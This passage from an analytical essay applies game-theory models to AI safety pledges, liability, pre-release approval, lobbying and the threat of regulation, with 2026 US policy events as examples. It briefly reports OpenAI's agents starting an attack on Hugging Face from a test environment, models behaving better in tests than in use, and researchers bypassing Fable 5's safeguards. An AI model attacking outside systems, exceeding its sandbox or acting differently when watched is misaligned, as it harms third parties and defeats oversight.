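Labs that expect to compete over many generations of models might keep such a pledge without a court to enforce it. Suppose an early release sets off a race in every later generation. With α = 0.7, the lab that releases early gains 0.14 once and loses 0.14 in each later generation, because its payoff is 0.215 when the labs race and 0.358 when they wait together. At Qi's discount rate, a generation 2.40 units away counts for 79 percent of the present one, so the future losses add up to about 0.53, far more than the gain. The first-mover advantage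 cancels out in this repeated version, because it raises the gain from breaking the pledge and the loss from the race that follows by the same amount. Qi, by contrast, says that cooperation is easier when the advantage is small.

The agreement collapses if the labs think each generation has more than about a 36 percent chance of being the last one that matters. A lab that believes the next model will settle the contest has little reason to keep its word.

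### A model in which labs choose whether to promise

In evolutionary game theory, players copy whoever is doing better instead of reasoning carefully. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use it in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to ask whether voluntary pledges work better than punishing everyone who takes risks.

The model starts with two teams racing towards a large prize. At every step, a team can be safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which is free and 50 percent faster. Each step also brings a small income, which the teams share according to speed. If the winner has been unsafe, a disaster may wipe out its earnings. With the paper's settings and a 60 percent chance of disaster, two safe teams earn 51 each per step. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 61 and the safe team earns 0.6. Two unsafe teams earn 31 each. Each team therefore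 earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if they had both been safe.

Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be safe at every step. The agreement stands only if both accept, and joining costs a small fee per step. Teams can follow one of five strategies:

| Strategy | Joins the agreement? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Yes | Safe if the other team joins, unsafe otherwise, never punishes |
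| Enforcer | Yes | Same as the keeper, but punishes a partner that cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe loner | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows the cheat. In the main examples it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat falls behind any safe team that keeps its normal speed of 1. The enforcer also loses some speed. In a second version, an outside institution replaces the enforcers.

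Han and colleagues model a hundred teams that meet in pairs, copy more successful teams and occasionally try a new strategy, and they calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails. Refusing to join the pledge lowers a team's payoff, because keepers and enforcers act unsafely towards anyone who refuses. At a 60 percent chance of disaster, an open risk-taker gets a payoff of 31 against an enforcer, compared with 61 against a trusting partner. Two enforcers get 51 each, less the fee.

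When the chance of disaster is below about one in three, open risk-takers prevail. Above that, enforcers take over, and at the highest levels of danger teams act safely even without an agreement.

In two situations, punishing only teams that break a safety pledge works better than punishing all risk-taking. The first is when the danger is low and punishers can impose severe penalties but lose little by doing so. Blanket penalties then make teams play safe even when they would jointly do better by taking risks, whereas under pledges, teams that openly take risks go unpunished because they have broken no promise. The second is when the danger is moderate and punishers lose a lot by punishing. Many teams then remain unsafe under blanket penalties, and fewer do under pledges. When the danger is high, both approaches work. Pledges are also practical because no regulator has to know in advance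 how dangerous a new technology is.

But Han and colleagues count only the teams' earnings. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe teams earn 62 each and two safe teams earn 51 each, so the paper calls penalties in this range over-regulation. If the disaster also caused the public a loss as large as the prize, that loss would outweigh the teams' gain. People outside AI labs may therefore want the penalties that the paper calls over-regulation.

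The agreement is also firmer than a real framework because it has one fixed meaning, partners always notice cheating, and a team can't rewrite it halfway through the race. A lab that amends its real framework before a release goes from joiner to open risk-taker without being punished. The only remaining deterrent is the threat that other labs will lower their own standards, as OpenAI has reserved the right to do. That threat may discourage rivals, but carrying it out exposes the public to two careless labs.

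### When rivals can't see inside the lab

Any threat of this kind requires rivals to notice a breach in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how much delay an agreement can tolerate. Two labs each choose a development speed, from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady pace below that maximum. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced lab stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both labs' profits, and the risk can grow as the lab gets further ahead of safety research.

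The labs can agree to advance exactly as fast as safety research, and to race forever if either one departs from that pace. When the danger is moderate, they can sustain the agreement if and only if both would earn at least as much from keeping that pace forever as from racing forever. The threat of a race deters departures here, as the threat of losing trust did in the simple condition.

The paper then adds the lag between developing a model and deploying it, which lets a lab race without its rival knowing. Once the rival finds out, it can go no faster than full speed, so it never makes up the lost ground.

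To show the scale, this example applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. Suppose a year of full-speed work by one lab multiplies its own profit by 2.7 and divides its rival's by 2.5. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and labs discount the future at 20 percent a year. For simplicity, the yearly rate of disaster is the same however far a lab gets ahead of safety research. The two middle columns are in years of current profit.

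| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Value of racing forever | Value of pacing forever | Longest lag the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 6.7 | None |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Under 2 months |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 23 months |

At a 10 percent rate and a lag of eight months, a cheating lab gains a permanent lead worth four months of full-speed work, which just offsets the added danger. Below 5 percent, no agreement holds even if the labs can see everything, and above 50 percent, the agreement holds however long the lag is. Agreements are therefore most fragile when labs think the danger is real but modest, and the lab that privately sees less danger than its rival will leave first.

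Between 5 and 50 percent, racing is also an equilibrium. Each lab would prefer that both pace, but will race if it expects its rival to race. A pledge with no penalty could still help if it convinces each lab that the other intends to pace. Such cheap talk is less promising in Qi's model, where labs always have a reason to undercut each other.

The paper suggests shortening the lag by having outside evaluators inside the lab track its progress. OpenAI's four evaluators could do this, although a rival that waits for their published reports still learns late. Rivals learned sooner from OpenAI's announcement about Astra, made while the model was in development. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that in September 2026 the state's governor signed one law that sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and another that creates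 a register of auditors.

### When a broken pledge breaks the law

Law can add a penalty that doesn't depend on customers' memories or rivals' threats. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, implement and publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

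The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a lab is following its framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

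The maximum fine of $1 million is very little money for a large lab. In the example with a limit of 90, leadership facing G = 120 would keep its pledge only if the expected cost of breaking it rose by 30. If one unit is $10 million, that is $300 million, or 300 maximum fines. SB 53 probably does more by raising the chance that someone notices a breach than by imposing fines, since a written framework gives investigators something to compare with what the lab did.

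SB 53 requires large labs to have a safety framework and penalizes lying about it, but leaves labs free to change it. A lab can announce weaker rules one day and release a model under them the next without lying.

Older laws may have more force. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

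California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to give up profits would deter much better than a fixed fine, because it takes away G however large G is. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and no court has ruled on the claims.

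The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a similar power over deceptive practices throughout the country. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its subpoenas asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials matter because judging deception means comparing what a company tells people with what it does. At the start of October the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

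AI companies had signed the White House accord the day before the FTC's confirmation. The accord publicly promises "robust internal controls," and the FTC can check that promise against the facts. If the FTC brought a case over it, the voluntary pledge would have legal consequences that the signatories never agreed to.

Pledges can also constrain labs that have withdrawn them. Wildeford points out that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. If most labs test for a danger before release, a lab that deletes the test from its framework may still be found negligent for skipping it. This protection weakens as more labs drop the test, since the common practice then changes.

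### Would labs promise less?

One objection to enforcement is that it will lead labs to make fewer or vaguer promises. A lab that faces a penalty for missing a three-month testing deadline can promise to test "regularly" instead, and nobody can show that it broke its promise.

An extension of the trust example shows when this happens. Suppose a precise pledge earns trust worth 10 a year and a vague one earns 6. Even a lab that means to keep a precise pledge will sometimes slip, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late. Let q be the yearly chance that the lab pays the penalty F for an honest slip. The pledge is then worth 10 − q × F a year, and a deliberate breach costs F on top of the lost trust. With d = 0.9, the lab keeps its pledge while

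G ≤ 9 × (10 − q × F) + F

If q is 10 percent, a penalty of 300 is needed to hold the lab at G = 120. But the lab would switch to the vague pledge at any penalty above 40, because the precise one would then be worth less than 6 a year. If q is only 2 percent, a penalty of 37 is enough, and the precise pledge is still worth more than 9 a year. The objection is therefore right about laws that punish honest mistakes, but much weaker against laws that punish only deliberate breaches and lies.

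SB 53's good-faith exemption lowers q. California's legislature added the exemption while reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The exemption makes it safer for labs to make precise promises, but the smaller penalty gives them less reason to keep them.

Another reply, from the model by Han and colleagues, is that refusing to promise is informative. Once an agreement is offered, partners can recognise the teams that stay out and treat them accordingly. This works only if the refusal is plain, and the model's five strategies don't include signing something vague. A vague framework lets a lab appear to have joined while staying as free as one that openly takes risks. Rules on what a framework must contain can limit this. SB 53 requires large labs to describe how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, though a lab can meet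 that requirement, as OpenAI's framework does, without saying how much risk is too much.

Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, as the objection would predict. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and competition would have produced the same result without the law. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would require labs to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had just had such an incident and had good reason to look responsible. The request also suits a lab that is about to pay for better monitoring anyway, because a legal duty would make its rivals pay for it too.

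## A regulator that must approve the release

California's SB 53 penalizes a lab for lying about its safety framework but lets the lab rewrite the framework the day before a release. A regulator that had to approve each release could stop a dangerous one even if the lab's framework allowed it. In the condition G > p × F + K, a refusal removes the whole gain G, and a lab can hardly launch a public product in secret. The regulator would have to decide which releases to approve when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is and the lab may honestly disagree.

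### Testing first, then a decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single lab that has finished an AI system and can sell it to as many people as it likes in each of two periods. Buyers pay for what the system does for them, so the price doesn't reflect harm to outsiders. Neither the lab nor the regulator knows how large that harm is. Beta testing, which releases the system to a limited group, may reveal this, and is more likely to do so with a larger group. If the harm turns out to be large, the lab can withdraw the system in the second period.

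The numbers in this example are invented, but the formulas come from the paper. The market is 100 million people, and each user pays the lab 10 per period. The regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the system is harmful, in which case each user causes 40 of damage to other people. The expected damage is therefore 16 per user, more than the 10 the system is worth. The chance that a test shows whether the system is harmful is the square root of the share of the market that takes part, so a test on 25 million people has a 50 percent chance of doing so. For simplicity, the lab bears none of the damage itself and both periods count equally.

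With no regulator, the lab sells to everybody in both periods, and the expected loss to society is 6 × 100 × 2 = 1,200 (all totals are in millions). A ban gives 0. A test on 25 million people has an expected loss of 25 × 6 = 150. The test is conclusive half the time, and 60 percent of conclusive results are favorable. A full release after a favorable result is worth 1,000, so the test has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 300, or 150 after subtracting the loss. The net gain would be 130 for a test on 10 million people and 124 for a test on 50 million. If the test is inconclusive, the regulator refuses the full release because the expected damage is still 16.

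### Why a tax on harm falls short

In Qi's release race, a tax equal to the harm is not enough because labs still want to release first. Guerreiro and colleagues model a single lab, and there the tax is not enough because the lab and the regulator disagree about the danger.

Suppose the lab must pay for any damage, which comes to 40 per user if the system proves harmful. A lab that, like the regulator, puts the chance of harm at 40 percent expects to pay 16 per user, so it makes the same calculation as the regulator and tests on 25 million people. A lab that puts the chance at 20 percent expects to pay 8 per user. That leaves an expected profit of 2 per user, so it sells to everybody at once. Liability in court works the same way, since the lab pays after the damage.

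The regulator could instead charge 16 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. Optimism then no longer lowers the lab's bill, but it still raises what the lab expects to gain from a test. A lab that thinks the system is 80 percent likely to be harmless tests on 44 million people. To reduce that to 25 million, the regulator would have to add a surcharge that depends on the lab's optimism and comes to 100 for a test of that size. But only the lab knows what it believes, and it can avoid the surcharge by claiming to be as worried as the regulator.

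The table shows how many millions of people get the system in the first period under each rule.

| Lab's estimate of the chance of harm | Tax on actual harm | Advance tax of 16 per user | Advance tax of 18 per user | Approval, with a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| 35% | 66 | 29 | 17 | 25 |
| 20% | 100 | 44 | 25 | 25 |

Unlike a single tax rate, the same approval rule suits every lab, because the regulator doesn't need to know what the lab believes. The regulator limits the first release to 25 million people, then allows a full release if the test shows that the system is harmless and orders a withdrawal otherwise. Any lab at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to sell to more people than that, so it sells exactly up to the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage rule reaches the social optimum.

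Approval can have only a small advantage over an advance tax. If the lab's estimate is 20 percent, society gets 133 under the tax of 16 and 150 under approval. The regulator needs the same estimate of the harm for both rules. Approval has a much larger advantage over liability, since society gets 0 from the same lab under a tax on actual harm. Liability also fails when the lab can't pay. If a lab can lose no more than its revenue, even one that shares the regulator's estimate has a 60 percent chance of keeping 10 per user and otherwise breaks even, so it releases to everybody. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies, which makes this limit on losses more realistic.

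"Social optimum" here means the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic lab is right and the chance of harm is 20 percent, an immediate full release is worth 1,000 and the two-stage rule only 450. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that labs are never more pessimistic than society, and they judge welfare by society's beliefs. Their proof therefore gives no reason to think that a regulator's estimate will be better than a lab's.

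### When the lab chooses how novel to be

The 2026 paper starts with a finished system. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), lets the lab choose how far to go beyond existing technology. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects are harder to predict. When the lab makes this choice, requiring approval for release no longer guarantees the best outcome.

Another invented example shows why. A lab can build a familiar, harmless system worth 10 per user in each of two periods. Selling it to 100 million people in both periods brings in 2,000 million. Or the lab can build a novel system worth 40 per user, which must be tested in the first period and can be sold only in the second. It has a 60 percent chance of passing, and even if it passes, the remaining doubts imply an expected harm of 30 per user. As in the earlier version of the paper, a tiny test is enough. The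 lab builds the novel system because it expects 0.6 × 100 million × 40 = 2,400 million from it. Society gets 0.6 × 100 million × (40 − 30) = 600 million instead of 2,000 million.

The regulator could announce that it will refuse anything so novel. But once the system exists and has passed its test, approving it brings a net gain of 1,000 and refusing it brings nothing, so the regulator will approve it, and the lab foresees this. The same kind of commitment problem undermines safety pledges, except that here the regulator is the one that can't keep its word.

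Society may want more novelty than an unregulated lab would choose, because careful testing and withdrawal make it safer to experiment. Either way, a regulator that acts only at release is too late to influence what the lab builds. It would need a say before a large training run, when the lab has not yet spent its money.

### Rules for the lab or for its customers

A lab often sells its model to companies that adapt it for hospitals, banks or schools. The law can put safety duties on the lab, on these companies or on both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak rule for these companies alone can make the final product less safe than no rule would.

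In the simplest version of the model, the lab raises the product to some level of safety, and then the specialist may raise it further. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Customers value safety, so revenue equals the final safety level. In this example, the lab and the specialist split the revenue equally.

With no rule, the lab raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875. The lab doesn't skimp on safety because the specialist would not make up the difference. If the lab did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the lab's income would halve.

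Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.50 it already reaches. If the lab then does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself. That costs the specialist 0.240 and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes the product, for a profit of about 0.005. The lab's income falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but its costs disappear, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The lab therefore does nothing, and the product drops to 0.49.

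In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect. A floor of 0.38 would leave the product at 0.38, nearly a quarter less safe than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor with this effect exists for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. If the firms can renegotiate the split after the regulator sets the floor at 0.49, the lab takes 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist's profit falls to zero.

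The result changes when the regulator raises the floor or places it elsewhere. These figures apply the paper's formulas with an equal split:

| Floor on the lab | Floor on the specialist | Safety of the lab's model | Safety of the final product | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
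| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strong floor on the specialist alone reaches a safety level of 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, and any extra cost would drive it out of business. Floors on both firms reach the same level and leave both better off than with no rule. Each firm wanted the other to do more but could not trust it to follow through, and the law solves this by binding both. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. Their example also implies that a lab will prefer a law that binds its customers too, since a floor on the lab alone cuts its profit by a third.

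Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors backfired in these games too, mostly when they were set just below the level firms would have reached anyway and applied mainly to the specialist.

All of this assumes that customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help strangers attack a power grid. For that kind of harm, the free-riding argument still applies to how firms share the safety work, but the finding that both firms gain from a strong rule no longer holds.

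### How lobbying moves the standard

So far the regulator has wanted whatever is best for the public. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of how industries win tariffs, drops that assumption. An interest group tells the government how much support it will give for each possible policy. The government values both this support and public welfare, which it weights by a. If the group's offers reflect what each policy is worth to it, the government chooses the policy that maximises a times public welfare plus the policy's value to the group.

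Let s be the strictness of a safety standard, and suppose that 10 is best for the public. Any other standard costs the public (s − 10)²/2, and each unit of strictness costs the lab 3. The government then maximises

−a(s − 10)²/2 − 3s

Raising s by a little improves the public's part by a × (10 − s) and costs the lab 3. These balance when

**s = 10 − 3/a**

A government that values public welfare and the lab's support equally (a = 1) sets the standard at 7, while one that gives public welfare three times as much weight as the lab's support sets it at 9.

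At a = 1, the cut from 10 to 7 saves the lab 9. The government needs support worth at least 4.5 to make up for the public's loss, so both sides can gain from the deal. At a = 3, the cut saves the lab 3 and requires support worth at least 1.5. The lab therefore lobbies even a conscientious government, though it gains less from doing so. Besides bribes, support can include campaign spending, jobs in a legislator's district or expert help in writing a bill.

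If safety campaigners value each unit of strictness at 2 and can offer support of their own, the net pressure for a looser standard falls from 3 to 1, and the standard at a = 1 rises to 9. A firm may also want some regulation, as in the example with two floors. If the lab prefers a standard of 6 and its loss grows as (s − 6)²/2, the regulator sets a standard of (10a + 6)/(a + 1), which is 8 at a = 1.

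Moderately weakening a planned safety floor can do more harm than dropping it. In the example by Laufer and colleagues, if a legislature plans a floor of 0.6 for specialists and lobbyists persuade it to accept 0.4, the product ends up at 0.4, less safe than if the legislature had done nothing. Minimum standards that are too low cause a similar problem in Qi's release race.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

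On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each lab. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, labs could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

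Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would bar every other federal agency from halting a model and would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

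The draft's rule is close to the reverse of the one Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Their regulator restricts a release when the harm is uncertain and lifts the restriction once a test shows that the harm is small. Under the draft, the lab benefits when the harm is uncertain. In the example with 100 million users, a 40 percent chance of harm with no test result would justify a refusal in their model, but it would be hard to present to a judge as a foreseeable and imminent danger.

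In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic seemed more worried about rules being enforced against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said it did too little for public safety, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that summer, because it lacked rule-making power and had weaker emergency shutdown authority. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, objected that a low threshold for counting as a frontier developer could hurt start-ups.

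Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced with critical commentary in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law, and that Anthropic would revise the section on state law to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He wrote that the blocking power was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. According to iXBT, Anthropic also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and to propose measures against labs shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic had not published a revised draft by 22 October.

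The lobbying model partly fits this episode. A company that only wanted to minimise its costs would have asked for no federal law, or for one that just cancelled state laws. Anthropic asked for mandatory tests and outside evaluators, which looks more like the lab whose preferred standard is 6. In June it had publicly called for government authority to block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported, and had said that states should keep their full powers unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The October draft offered less on both counts. If a federal standard of 6 replaces a state standard of 7, the public is worse off.

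Bullock argued that the weaker shutdown power could be sensible even for someone who takes safety seriously, because emergency powers are the easiest part of such a law for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had some reason to fear this.

### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order did not require labs to get a licence, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that it could not have done so without a statute.

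Ten days later the government used a different power when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, and Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

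Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the flaw as potentially narrow and quotes security executive Katie Moussouris saying that such information helps defenders far more than attackers. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

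Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, said on 26 June that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

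The GPT-5.6 release resembles the first stage of the rule in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. In May 2026, they described US policy as relying on liability after harm occurs, whereas the European Union bans some uses and provides for testing before full deployment. Within weeks, the US government was restricting who could use two labs' new models. But their rule also requires a second stage, in which the regulator decides on wider release based on the test results. Nobody outside the process knew what GPT-5.6's vetted users were supposed to find out, or what result would have kept the model off the market.

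The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

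Secret criteria weaken the incentive to be careful. A lab compares the government's chance of stopping a careless release with its chance of stopping a careful one. Suppose a shutdown costs the lab 150. If the government stops half of careless releases and a tenth of careful ones, carelessness adds 0.4 × 150 = 60 to the lab's expected costs. If it stops half of both, carelessness adds nothing, even though careful releases are now stopped more often. Anthropic had described Fable 5's safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market, and the government shut the model down anyway.

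The order may still have prevented harm, since few people outside government know what officials feared. The episode gave labs a strong reason to talk to the Commerce Department before their next release. Whether that makes them safer or only more compliant depends on what the department asks for. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the company was fighting this in court. A regulator with wide discretion and a grievance may not act like the one in the model, which aims only at public welfare.

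### What a regulator can learn without the lab

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the test results. They write that their regulator has to learn something that neither side knows yet, rather than extract secrets from a lab. Real labs run most of the tests themselves and know a good deal about a model by the time a regulator asks about it.

Some information reaches the government by other routes. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. But labs take part voluntarily, so a lab that expects a bad result can decline. A draft bill in the House would give the centre a formal role and $100 million a year, according to the privacy association IAPP. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, as Amazon's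 researchers did with Fable 5. They reported a gap in the safeguards to officials, but hadn't established whether it made attacks any easier than they already were. Officials had to weigh the report against Anthropic's own account.

Competition can make labs' reports less reliable. In the earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by the economists Callander and Li in which established firms give the regulator useful information. These firms profit from existing products, so, like the regulator, they want new technology approved only if it improves on what exists. New entrants have no existing profits to lose, so they push for approval whatever the effect on society.

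A regulator can partly make up for what it doesn't know by choosing what happens when it receives no evidence. In the example with 100 million users, the default is refusal, so a lab gains nothing by hiding a bad test result and has good reason to show a good one. If the default is approval, as in Anthropic's draft, the lab benefits from hiding a bad result. The US Constitution may limit the regulator's choice of default. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, the government might have to justify each refusal.

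Refusing release by default doesn't help when a test wrongly shows that a system is harmless. A lab may test badly or choose easy tests, or the model may behave better in a test than in use. Let m be the chance that a harmful system appears harmless in a seemingly conclusive test. The net gain from the two-stage rule with 25 million testers is then 150 − 600 × m. If m is above a quarter, the rule does worse than a ban. The regulator therefore needs people who can check the lab's tests, and access to the model so they can run their own.

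Approval at release also does not cover what happens earlier, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began from a test environment. To catch this, a regulator would need access to the lab's logs during training and testing. Neither the voluntary framework's 30 days of early access nor a test on the public provides that.

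## Public campaigns and the threat of regulation

The threat of regulation can change what a lab does even if no rule is issued. A lab whose leadership expects a licensing law may tighten its own safety framework in the hope that officials will then decide not to regulate it. Campaigners may boycott the lab to make it act sooner. In the condition G > p × F + K, a new law and lost customers are both part of F. The timing of both is uncertain because it depends on what each side expects the others to do.

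*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a contest between a firm, a regulator and an activist group. The two economists had oil companies, banks and food makers in mind, and nothing in the model is specific to AI.

### A firm and a regulator wait for each other

Suppose a firm does something harmful and could stop voluntarily at a cost of c a year. A regulator can also force it to stop at any time, which costs the firm c + k a year, where k covers the extra paperwork, inspections and badly fitting rules. The regulator gains s a year if the firm stops voluntarily, but only s − q if it has to impose a rule, because enforcement costs it q a year. In the model, self-regulation and public regulation are both permanent, and either one ends the game. For an AI lab, self-regulation would mean adopting a safety framework and following it, and public regulation might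 mean a licensing law.

Both sides prefer self-regulation to a law, because it saves k and q. But the firm would most like to carry on as before, which is the outcome the regulator likes least.

In equilibrium, neither side can act at a predictable time. If everyone knew that the regulator would act next month, the firm would self-regulate just beforehand and save k. A regulator that expected this would drop its plans and save q, and then the firm would have no reason to do anything. But if the firm does nothing, the regulator wants to act. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each side acting at random at a steady rate. These rates can describe how unsure each side is about when the other will move, so neither side has to randomize deliberately.

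A player acts at random only if acting now and waiting are worth the same to it, and this fixes both rates. Let γ (gamma) be the yearly rate at which the regulator acts, and r the discount rate that both sides use. If the firm self-regulates now, it pays c every year from now on. If it waits, it pays nothing until the regulator acts and c + k a year after that. Discounting shrinks the later cost by a factor of γ/(γ + r), so the firm is indifferent when

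c = (c + k) × γ/(γ + r), which gives **γ = r × c/k**

Let φ (phi) be the rate at which the firm self-regulates. The regulator gets s − q a year if it acts now. If it waits for the firm, it gets s a year from some later date. It is indifferent when

s − q = s × φ/(φ + r), which gives **φ = r × (s − q)/q**

Egorov and Harstad arrive at the same two rates. Each player's rate depends on the other's costs, because each has to keep the other indifferent.

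With r = 0.05, s = 10, q = 4, c = 3 and k = 2, self-regulation and public regulation each have a rate of 0.075, or a chance of about 7 percent in any given year, so they are equally likely to come first. The table shows what happens when enforcement costs the regulator less or more.

| Regulator's yearly cost (q) | Self-regulation rate | Public regulation rate | Chance that self-regulation comes first | Average wait for either |
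|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 73% | 3.6 years |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 6.7 years |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.075 | 14% | 11.4 years |

Egorov and Harstad point out a perverse result: the higher a regulator's cost of regulating, q, the more likely it is to end up doing so. A firm that faces a reluctant regulator can self-regulate rarely and still leave the regulator just willing to wait. If q is higher than s, however, the regulator never acts and the firm never has to self-regulate. Few governments have the staff to test frontier models, so q is probably high for AI. If it is high but below s, labs will be slow to bind themselves, and the rules that do come will usually be public ones.

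The waits are long because both rates are proportional to the discount rate r. If both sides discounted at 20 percent a year instead of 5, the average wait at q = 4 would fall from 6.7 years to 1.7.

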